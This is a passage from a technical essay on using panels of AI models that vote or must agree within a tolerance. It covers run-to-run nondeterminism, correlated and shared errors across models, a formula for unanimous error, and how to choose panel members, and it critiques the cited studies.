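ε limits only the distance between outputs, not their distance from the correct value, so setting it below the margin of error a user can accept doesn't keep results within that margin. Suppose three models read a bar chart whose axis runs from 50 to 100, and all three assume it starts at 0. A bar that stands for 86 then looks like 72, and the models return 72.0, 72.1 and 72.2. These outputs agree within 0.5, and even within 0.3, but all are about 14 too low.

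In essay grading, close agreement among models can be weak evidence of accuracy. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) compared human and AI scores for graduate students' academic writing in a second language. The models agreed with one another more than with the human assessors in nearly every comparison. The highest rates at which a model and a human scored within one point of each other ranged from 59% to 88%. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that models tended to agree with one another more than human raters did. On 91 of 103 criteria, however, replacing one human with the best model did not lower the group's agreement.

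Part of this agreement may come from cautious scoring. *MAGIC* (2025) found that its AI graders kept their scores near the middle of the range, while human graders were more likely to use all of it. Two graders who ignored the essays and picked scores from 1 to 6 at random, with every score equally likely, would come within one point of each other 44% of the time. If each instead gave a 3 on 40% of essays, a 4 on 40%, a 2 on 10% and a 5 on 10%, still at random, the figure would be 82%. An operator would learn almost nothing from seeing such a pair agree within one point. An operator can better judge the models' agreement by comparing it with how often their scores would agree if the essays were shuffled.

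### The lower limit set by one model's own variation

A model often gives different outputs to the same question. If the tolerance ε is smaller than this variation, two runs of the same model would fail to agree, so there is little point in expecting different models to agree. If a model's outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, ε has to be about 2.8σ for two runs to agree 95% of the time.

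Some of this variation is deliberate. Most services choose each token at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), but the output can still change because rounding depends on the order of additions. In the 16-bit format BF16, which many models use, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 gives 1.0078 in one order and exactly 1 in another.

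In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups that differed in the type and number of processors and in batch size, the number of requests handled together. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. The two models that don't write out long chains of reasoning varied by under 2 points even in BF16.

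The runs diverged when rounding changed which of two nearly tied tokens ranked first. In one case, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one set-up, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Everything the model wrote after that point could differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that variation between runs had a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model's numbers should therefore be least stable on questions where it is unsure.

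Customers of an AI service can't control most of this. Willison (2025) reports that Thinking Machines Lab identified changing server load as the main cause, because the load determines the batch size. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites an example from the same lab, in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different completions in 1,000 identical runs at temperature 0.

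Khatchadourian and Franco tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs per condition. At temperature 0, two small models returned identical text every time, while GPT-OSS-120B did so in only 12.5% of runs (95% interval 3.5% to 36%). They conclude that smaller models suit regulated work better. Five models are weak evidence for a rule about size, and their test counts any rewording as a difference. A numerical quorum depends on how much the extracted number changes, which may be zero even when all the surrounding text differs.

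When the number changes between runs, it may jump. A single different token can change a leading digit or the rest of a calculation, so a model might return 41.2 on nineteen runs and 57.0 on the twentieth. A standard deviation describes this pattern badly, so an operator would do better to repeat a sample of questions under normal working conditions and look at every difference between runs. The tolerance should be wide enough to cover the ordinary scatter but not the jumps, which are errors the quorum is meant to catch.

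Operators who run their own models can also reduce the variation at its source. Yuan and colleagues propose storing a model's weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes results independent of batch size in SGLang, a program that serves models. This mode slows the model down by 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version.

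Another option is to ask each model several times and compare the typical answers. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* compared models' treatment recommendations with those of a team of clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5's first reply agreed with the team in 48.6% of cases, and its most frequent reply out of four agreed in 66.3%. Agreement barely changed for GPT-5.2, from 68.2% to 68.0%, and fell for GPT-4o, from 72.9% to 69.3%. These percentages aren't exactly comparable, because the most frequent replies cover fewer cases, for example 98 instead of 107 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

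A model that always agrees with itself can still express false certainty. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* gave older models 180 rating questions from a study in which 24 medical experts had tried to reach agreement. It counted ratings as agreeing if the middle half spanned no more than one point. Llama 3, with five prompts per question, met this standard on all 180 questions at temperature 0 and on about 90% at temperatures of 0.7 and 1. The experts met it on 78%, so at temperature 0 Llama 3 was consistent on all 39 questions that had divided them.

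### Thresholds that change with the question

A fixed tolerance is awkward when the same coordinator handles both small and large numbers, or both routine and dangerous decisions. Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues proposed a voter whose threshold changes with the state of the system. In their hypothetical aircraft, take-off and landing produce values up to 5, and the threshold is one tenth of that maximum, or 0.5. Cruising produces values up to 20, and the threshold is one seventh of that maximum, or about 2.85. The threshold is tighter during take-off and landing because a wrong output is most dangerous then.

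Their simulation used a simpler version. The true value followed a sine wave between 50 and 150, and the errors in the three copies were spread evenly between −e and e. One voter kept a fixed threshold of 0.5. The other, the dynamic voter, set its threshold at 1% of the true value, so it moved between 0.5 and 1.5. At e = 1, Latif-Shabgahi and colleagues report that the dynamic voter was 23% better on safety (fewer wrong outputs) and about 27% better on reliability (more correct ones). It also did better than the fixed voter with five inputs.

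This is weak evidence for dynamic thresholds, because the margin for a correct output widened along with the threshold. At e = 1, no input was more than 1 from the true value. When the true value was above 100, as it was for half of the wave, the dynamic voter's threshold and margin were both above 1. Two of any three inputs then always agreed, and whatever the voter output counted as correct. The fixed voter's output had to be within 0.5 of the true value throughout. The dynamic threshold was also twice as wide as the fixed one on average, so the test mixes the effect of a changing threshold with that of a wider one.

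One of their worked examples shows the same problem. The true value is 8, the inputs are 8.9, 8.0 and 10.0, and the dynamic threshold is 1.25. The voter with the dynamic threshold outputs 8.9, which they class as correct. The voter with a fixed threshold of 0.6 abstains, and 8.9 would be wrong under that threshold because it is 0.9 from the true value.

A more reliable result of the simulation is that five-input voters gave fewer wrong outputs than three-input voters, but also fewer correct ones. The scan statistic explains part of this, because the injected errors were evenly spread. With e = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, w is 0.25, so two of three inputs agree 88% of the time, while three of five agree 73%.

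A panel of AI models cannot copy the simulated voter, because calculating the threshold requires the true value. It can instead use the version based on operating modes, with a separate tolerance for each type of question, or use a relative tolerance. It should not derive ε from the spread of the outputs. For outputs of 10, 50 and 90, setting ε to the standard deviation would give a tolerance of 40, and 10 would count as agreeing with 50.

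### Measured sweeps of the tolerance

Few studies of AI outputs vary the tolerance and report how both coverage and precision change. Most use a single value. Khatchadourian and Franco, for instance, allow financial figures to differ by 5% because auditors commonly treat smaller differences as immaterial. That value is based on the accuracy users need and doesn't show how far correct outputs from the models differ. Their limit is also unclear. They say that $1.05 million in place of $1.00 million would fail, but their formula rejects only differences greater than 0.05, and this difference is exactly 0.05 when written in millions.

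*FORUM* (2026) tests a range of cut-offs on a task in which several models each draw a box around an object described in words. It groups boxes by their overlap, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Moving the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on one benchmark and 1.0 on another. A likely reason is that two models either box the same object, with a large overlap, or different objects, with hardly any, so few pairs fall between the two cut-offs. When pairwise differences leave a wide gap like this, any tolerance inside the gap gives nearly the same result. The sweep measures accuracy but not coverage, so it only partly shows how the tolerance changes what is accepted.

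Changing the number of labels is a rough substitute for changing the tolerance, since a coarser scale puts more answers under each label. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) graded each student response ten times and raised the required share of matching grades from 55% to 95%. With two possible grades, coverage fell from 98.2% to 85.6% and accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.1%. With five, coverage fell from 92.8% to 54% and accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%. The finer scale lost far more coverage, but on both scales the stricter rule lost about 1.1 correct grades for each wrong one it avoided. These were repeated runs rather than votes by different models, and grading with only two options is easier to begin with.

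Testing organisations have more experience with tolerances than AI developers do. For the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, a program called e-rater checks the scores human readers give essays. The human score stands if the program's score is close enough, and otherwise a second person reads the essay (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). According to ETS, which developed e-rater, the final score therefore always comes from people. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (2012) analysed possible limits for the gap between human and program scores, and the test adopted a limit of 0.5 points.

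Attali, Williamson and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, deliberately biased the program to imitate training on weaker candidates. The need for extra readings rose by between 5% and 8%, while agreement on the overall writing score increased. Bias in one member of a pair thus shows up first as a need for more readings, which an operator may notice before the results are harmed.

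However, extra work does not guarantee better scores. The Center for Assessment (2021) compared two extremes with human essay raters, resolving every disagreement (a tolerance of zero) and resolving none, and checked how well the scores of two separate teams matched. Resolving every disagreement required further work on 79% of the papers but improved the match only slightly. The average difference between the teams' total scores fell from 2.6 to 2.5, and the share of papers that one team passed and the other failed fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The share of totals within two points of each other rose from 56% to 68%, but most of that gain came from a rounding effect. After a correction, the rise was from 64% to 68%.

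When models copy numbers out of documents, by contrast, a tolerance near zero makes sense. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) tested several current models on tables from ten papers and found that they reproduced the values reliably, differing mainly in which rows they extracted and how they wrote the names of methods. A 1% tolerance could hide copying errors, because neighbouring rows often hold similar values. If one model copies 0.912 and another copies 0.917 from the row below, the values differ by about 0.5% and would count as agreeing.

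*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses the strict rule. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each list numerical statements from a paper that need checking, and the system keeps a statement only if the quoted passage, the type of check and the printed number all match. GPT-5.5 later looks for errors that both lists missed.

Many disagreements in extraction are about what to record or how to word it, so no tolerance would resolve them. When two AI passes recorded figures from the same eleven sources for *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), one tended to list every task in a table and the other only the task attached to a quoted sentence. Exact text matching would have put their agreement at 11%, yet every numerical discrepancy came from a difference in what they had chosen to record. *From API to Action* found a similar pattern when four models extracted data from clinical trials of brain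 stimulation. The models agreed on more than 99% of yes-or-no items but gave matching text for only 48.6% of the descriptions of the stimulated area, mostly because they worded the same location differently. Both problems need a more precise question or a canonical form, and widening ε would only add chance matches.

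## Errors that several models share

Most of the calculations in the last two sections assumed that the models err independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption on human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Ron and colleagues later repeated the study with coding agents.

For Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a missile-defence program. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs. Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together.

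In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced the shared failures to their causes. Some programmers had made equivalent mistakes in the same difficult part of the problem, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs. They concluded that small changes in how the teams worked would not have prevented many of these failures.

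Avizienis and his colleagues, who had developed N-version programming, objected that the programmers were students, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, that the acceptance tests were too light and that the teams had not followed the full N-version method. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They pointed out that their critics' own experiments had also used students, and that they had claimed only that designers cannot take independence for granted, not that redundant programs were useless. One careful experiment in which independence fails is enough to support that claim. The criticisms are relevant to how large the effect would be in a well-run industrial project, which this experiment can't settle.

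### How often two wrong models give the same answer

A quorum gives a wrong answer only if its members fail on the same question and give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often each pair of models picked the same option on questions that both had answered wrongly. They used the stored answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

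When two models both answered a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random picks would match a third of the time, because each question has three wrong options. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%. Random picks would match 12.7% of the time there, because most questions have ten options. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of their shared errors, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

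More accurate models are more likely to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of the questions both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation above average, the figure is 74%. Coming from the same company adds 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, where sharing a base architecture adds another 8. Faulty answer keys could explain some of the accuracy effect, because accurate models that agree on the right answer are all marked wrong when the key is wrong.

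Shared errors also appeared in numerical ratings. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own hand labels for 450 résumé-job pairs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, they used a regression to estimate a correlation of about 0.65 between the models' deviations from the human ratings. The ratings are subjective, so some of this correlation may arise because people and models read the instructions differently.

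Comparing models with random guessing can overstate how often they share errors, because models favour some option letters over others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used a stricter baseline that shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves its letter preferences. On a set of 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions both got wrong (67%, against 31% under shuffling), as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14 (71% against 38%), and as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50% against 27%). The samples are small, and the Opus result was not statistically significant. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one of these, all four chose D but the answer key lists B, so the key may be wrong.

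Models can also agree because they prefer the same option letter, regardless of the question. When Ding reordered the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both avoided D regardless of the order. A coordinator can give each panel member the options in a different order, so that two models that lean towards the same letter end up with different answers. Letter preference is one of the few sources of shared error that an operator can remove without changing the panel, and at no extra expense.

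In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, with no question, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. For some pairs of models, agreement beyond chance reached 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Shared knowledge can't explain this agreement, because no answer was right. The measure allows for each model's overall letter preferences, so the models must have responded to the same features of the strings. They may have picked letters they saw. If the characters were drawn from the ordinary keyboard symbols, about three quarters of the strings would contain a capital A, B, C or D.

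Models often give the same wrong answer even on open-ended questions, which leave more room for answers to differ. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models erred on a question from MATH, a set of competition problems, the models gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

### Shared errors in numbers

Numerical estimates can be wrong in the same direction without being equal. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up directly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions and measured each error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of +1 and one ten times too low has −1.

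When each model's errors were averaged by question, the averages had a correlation of 0.83 across pairs of models. A few questions with enormous answers inflate that number, and correlations calculated to limit their influence are 0.64 to 0.67. Errors were not detectably more alike between models from the same family than between other models. An audit flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' shared average error per question by only 5.3%, so faulty answers are not the main cause of the shared errors.

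All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover near two million. A model in the middle of the observed range would estimate a true value of 10 billion as about 500 million. This trend accounts for only about 17% of the error that a model repeats on a question, and removing it left the correlations between models at 0.60 to 0.69.

When models' errors are correlated, their wrong answers tend to be closer together. If the errors of k models are normally distributed, with the same spread and a correlation r between any two, the chance that all k answers agree within a narrow tolerance is (1 − r)^(−(k−1)/2) times what it would be if the errors were independent. With r = 0.6, correlation multiplies this chance by 1.6 for two models, 2.5 for three and 6.3 for five. This increase is moderate, and a narrow tolerance still rejects most wrong groups. Correlation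 reduces the benefit of averaging much more. By the formula that Fortuna and Bertalanič use, n answers with correlation r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of them are equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, and adding more cannot raise this above 1.7.

These models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning. The measured correlations may not hold for the largest current models, which the study did not include.

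### A formula for unanimous error

*LLMs as a Jury* combines both kinds of sharing in one formula. It has three inputs, each measured on questions with known answers:

- a, the average accuracy of the panel's members;
- ρ, the average correlation between their errors, where each model scores 1 if it is wrong on a question and 0 if it is right;
- s, the shared-misconception rate, which is the probability that a wrong model gives the one wrong answer that other wrong models also tend to give.

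The formula assumes that questions differ in difficulty. Each question has its own probability p that a model answers it correctly, and given p, the models err independently. The values of p follow a beta distribution with mean a and concentration k = 1/ρ − 1. A higher ρ makes k smaller, so there are more questions that nearly every model gets right or nearly every model gets wrong. With a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, a model has a better than 90% chance of answering correctly on 59% of questions and a less than even chance on 17%.

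The probability that all M models are wrong is then

[(1−a)k / k] × [((1−a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1−a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)].

For a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, k is 1. With three models, the product is 0.2/1 × 1.2/2 × 2.2/3 = 0.088. Each factor is the chance that the next model is wrong, given that all the earlier ones were. The first model is wrong 20% of the time, the second 60% of the time if the first was wrong, and the third 73% of the time if both were. A fourth and fifth would be wrong 80% and 84% of the time if all the models before them were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, every factor would be 20%.

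The panel is unanimously wrong only if all M models also give the shared wrong answer, so the coordinator multiplies by s^M. The table shows the result for two values of s.

| Models | All wrong, independent | All wrong, ρ = 0.5 | Unanimously wrong, ρ = 0.5, s = 0.5 | Unanimously wrong, ρ = 0.5, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 9.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 8.8% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.0% | 0.44% | 4.6% |
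| 5 | 0.03% | 5.9% | 0.18% | 3.5% |

Going from three models to five makes it 25 times less likely that all are wrong if their errors are independent, but only a third less likely when the error correlation ρ is 0.5. The remaining protection depends mostly on s, the probability that a wrong model gives the shared wrong answer. If wrong models give different answers, each extra vote still eliminates many wrong groups, but if they share one misconception, extra votes help little. In this formula, two wrong models match with probability s², so the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured on Helm corresponds to an s of about 0.77, and the 42% on Hugging Face to about 0.65.

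Correlation also makes the models right together more often. With a = 0.8, three independent models are all right on 51% of questions, while three models with ρ = 0.5 are all right on 67%. At s = 0.9, the correlated panel therefore has higher coverage under unanimity than the independent panel (74% compared with 52%), but lower precision (91.3% compared with 98.9%).

### How well the formula fits

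*LLMs as a Jury* tests the formula on a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The table gives coverage and precision at both quorums, and the share of all questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions | 3 of 4: coverage / precision | 4 of 4: coverage / precision | Unanimously wrong: measured | Unanimously wrong: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
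| GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 98.8% / 97.9% | 93.5% / 98.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 94.2% / 98.5% | 85.0% / 99.5% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 71.8% / 88.8% | 53.4% / 92.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0% / 100% | 33.3% / 100% | 0% | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 40.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 100% | 0% | 1.6% |
| GPQA | 198 | 31.3% / 69.4% | 13.1% / 76.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 1,000 | 77.7% / 55.9% | 48.0% / 70.2% | 14.3% | 15.5% |

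The predicted rate of unanimous error is off by 0.9 percentage points on average. Most of the rates are also small, so the relative error can be large. On OlympiadBench, the prediction is little more than half the measured rate. The predicted accuracy of the panel when it has to answer every question is off by 2.8 points on average. The largest error is on AIME 2025, where the formula predicts 53.1% and the panel scored 43.3%.

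These predictions use a more detailed version of the formula. Because wrong answers can cluster around several misconceptions, this version replaces s^M with s₁^M + s₂^M + …, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of wrong answers in each cluster. With a single s, the formula predicts that the panel will be unanimously wrong on 41.1% of MMLU-Pro questions, nearly three times the measured rate. That figure is hard to reproduce, because the largest cluster on MMLU-Pro reportedly holds 75% of the wrong answers, and with that share the single-s formula could not exceed 0.75⁴, or 32%.

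The inputs come from the same questions as the results they predict, so the match mainly shows that a few summary numbers capture most of the panel's behaviour. Two further tests are stricter. The average error on accuracy stayed at 2.4 points when clusters measured on six benchmarks were used to predict the seventh, though a and ρ still came from the seventh. When Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K2-Thinking replaced two weaker panel members, the average errors were 3.6 points for accuracy and 1.4 for unanimous error. A few hundred labelled questions are enough to measure the inputs.

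The measured s is also biased upward on easy benchmarks, where lone errors are common. If only one of four models is wrong on a question, its answer forms the largest wrong cluster by default, even though no other model shares the error.

*LLMs as a Jury* concludes that unanimous error is close to zero in mathematics and appreciable in science, but its own results do not support such a clean division. The panel was unanimously wrong more often on OlympiadBench's maths problems than on GPQA's science questions. An appendix also counts no unanimous errors among 530 maths problems, while 99.5% precision on the 425 unanimous answers to MATH-500 implies two. The panel seldom agreed on GPQA, so a similar number of shared errors makes up a larger part of the answers it gives there.

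The GPQA precision of 76.9% is a rough estimate based on 20 right answers out of 26, with a 95% interval from 58% to 89%. Counting the two answers that the grading software wrongly rejected would raise it to 22 of 26, or 84.6%. The four real errors came from tendencies that all the models shared. On one question, all the models linked a faint absorption line to the hydrogen signal that astronomers usually associate with that energy, but the expected answer was the cold gas between the stars. On another, they all made the same assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

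### Whether different families help

The same study compares three ways to build a panel: sampling one model repeatedly, using three sizes of Qwen model, and using models from different families. The table shows the average correlation between members' errors.

| Panel | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, resampled | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
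| One family | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Different families | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Replacing repeated samples with different models reduces the correlation on every benchmark. At 80% accuracy, the formula gives an 11.2% chance that four answers from one model are all wrong, and a 6.4% chance for four answers from different families. The benefit of using models from different families, rather than different models from one family, is much less clear. The single-family panel had the lower correlation on three of the five benchmarks, and the difference between the two panels' mean correlations comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. Without it, both means are 0.49.

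Other studies suggest that a model's developer is a weak predictor of which errors it will make. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer added only a few percentage points, and Fortuna and Bertalanič detected no effect of model family.

*LLMs as a Jury* compared panels of distinct models with panels that resampled each of the same models, so that average accuracy was equal. Using distinct models raised panel accuracy by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, where 16.7 points is five problems. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

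On AIME 2024, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones less sharply in mixed panels of distinct models than in repeated samples from one model. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had more agreement behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.10 to 0.13 lower for the mixed panels. A mixed panel can therefore choose better answers even though its agreement is a slightly less reliable guide to which of them to trust. But agreement among repeated samples can also be misleading. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 samples agreed on a GPQA answer, the answer was wrong 48% of the time.

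### When the vote loses to the best model

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. The researchers conclude that better reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus.

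Shared errors clearly reduced this panel's accuracy by a lot. The average member scored 74.6%, and 15 independent models with that accuracy would have a correct majority on about 98% of questions. Some of the shared errors came from the questions themselves. The hardest questions included some about a document missing from the prompt, some about a court ruling issued after the models' training, and some whose right answer was "none of the above".

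The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models and scored almost ten points above their average. To do better, an operator would have to know already which models are best. Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, which they take to mean that the models collectively contain the knowledge but voting fails to recover it. But if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% figure is not evidence of knowledge.

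The voting rule also did not allow abstention. All 15 models were right on 95 questions, and all 15 were wrong on five. If the coordinator had answered only when all the models agreed, it would have given those 95 right answers and at most five wrong ones, for a precision of at least 95% on about a third of the questions. That is higher than the best model's overall accuracy, although the best model may do just as well on those easy questions.

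In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues pooled 25 answers from each of five open models, which ranged from 4 to 235 billion parameters, and tried five ways of combining the 125 votes. None was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On forecasts of events after the models' training, all five methods performed no better than chance.

Several features of that test explain the difference from the jury study. The questions had two possible answers, so models that were wrong all gave the same wrong answer. Every method had to answer every question. Most of the 125 votes were repeats, which added little, since raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. On one benchmark, a yes-or-no subset of Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was 5.7%, far below chance. That exam was built from questions that leading models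 had answered wrongly, which partly explains the low score.

In the jury study, the panel's unanimous answers on MATH-500 were right 99.5% of the time, even without a checker. This is evidence against the argument by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues that combining answers works in mathematics only because software can check the results and discard wrong ones. It more likely works because the models were accurate on those problems and a wrong number can take many values. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues are right, however, that counting votes cannot distinguish a unanimous right answer from a unanimous wrong one.

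When members are unequal, voting can do worse than the strongest member alone, even without shared errors. Suppose a model that is right 95% of the time joins two that are right 60% of the time, all independent, on yes-or-no questions. The majority is right 81.6% of the time, because the two weak models can outvote the strong one. Requiring all three to agree raises precision to 97.7% but lowers coverage to 35%. *LLMs as a Jury* reports that its panel does not beat the strongest member when abilities are very unequal. On its programming problems, for example, the panel scored 90.9% when it answered everything, while the best model alone scored 93.3%.

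The positive and negative results are therefore compatible. A panel does best when its members are about equally good, questions allow many different wrong answers, and the coordinator may abstain. If one model is clearly better than the others and every question must be answered, the operator would do better to use that model alone.

### Choosing members for joint accuracy

An operator who picks the most accurate models available may get a panel whose members make the same mistakes. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that picking the most accurate models is the best strategy when errors are independent and questions have two possible answers. This strategy can fail when errors are correlated. In their example, a panel made up largely of GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got a medical exam question wrong because nearly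 all of them made the same mistake. A more varied panel with an average accuracy of 72% got it right. This is one hand-picked question, so it is little evidence of how often this happens.

Suppose an operator is comparing pairs of models for a coordinator that asks two models and requires them to agree. On 1,000 labelled questions, model A is wrong on 100, B on 120 and C on 200. A and B are both wrong on 80 questions and give the same wrong answer on 70 of them. A and C are both wrong on 30 and give the same wrong answer on 10.

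| Panel | Both right | Same wrong answer | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 860 | 70 | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| A and C | 730 | 10 | 74.0% | 98.6% |

C is much less accurate than B, but pairing A with C instead of B avoids 60 wrong answers and loses 130 correct ones, or about 2.2 correct answers lost for each wrong one avoided. C is therefore the better partner if a wrong answer does more than about 2.2 times the harm of a missing one, and B is better if it does less. This comparison can't be made from each model's accuracy alone.

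Turkmen and colleagues express the value of adding a model in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When errors do not depend on which answer is true, the value of a new model is

- the information its answer gives about the truth,
- minus the overlap between its answer and those the panel already has,
- plus the dependence between its errors and the panel's errors.

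The surprising plus sign in the last line applies because their decision rule is given the full pattern of errors and can use it, for instance, to discount a second vote from a near-copy of another model. A quorum counts both votes in full, so shared errors only harm it. A panel chosen by this measure is therefore not necessarily the best one for a coordinator that only counts votes.

Methods that add one model at a time do so because the number of possible panels grows quickly with the number of candidates. For the panels discussed here, an operator can usually check every combination. Fifteen candidate models make 3,003 panels of five, and the coordinator can apply its rule to all of them using one stored set of answers, without calling the models again. The panel that scores best out of thousands will have done so partly by luck, so it needs to be tested on new questions.

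Low error correlation isn't enough to make a combination of models accurate, since a model that guesses at random has errors unrelated to any other model's but is useless. Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged the estimates of 4,928 combinations of two to five models. Among the five-model combinations, the error of the average was almost perfectly correlated with the members' individual errors (0.98) and had almost no relation to how correlated those errors were with each other (−0.10). Combining five models of similar accuracy gave results 6.6% better than the average of their single-model teams, but no combination was significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

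The jury study, by contrast, found that panels with less correlated errors gained more over their best member, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.66 depending on the benchmark. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the total error of an average, which a few inaccurate members can greatly increase. The jury study measured how much a vote improved on the best member, and inaccurate members may not change the result of a vote if their wrong answers differ from one another. Neither study measured the precision of a quorum that abstains, which depends directly on how often the members give the same wrong answer.

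Adding enough models does not remove the problem. For yes-or-no questions, Turkmen and colleagues derive the error that remains with an unlimited number of equally accurate, equally correlated models:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a) / √r),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ. Here r is the correlation between hidden difficulty scores, and each model errs when its score falls below a threshold. It is larger than the correlation between the errors themselves. At 80% accuracy, an error correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an r of about 0.75, and the remaining error is then about 16.5%, compared with 20% for a single model. The beta distribution in the jury study's formula gives almost the same answer, 17%, which is the share of questions on which a typical model is more likely to be wrong than right. A larger panel would report the majority's mistakes on those questions more consistently.

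Making copies of one model behave differently has worked less well than using different models. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature from 0.4 to 1.0, which more than quadrupled the spread of answers but changed the error of a ten-answer team by at most about 1%. Giving each of five different models its own method for breaking down the problem lowered the team's error by 4.6%, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompt changes they had tried.

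## Members that are compromised or that influence each other

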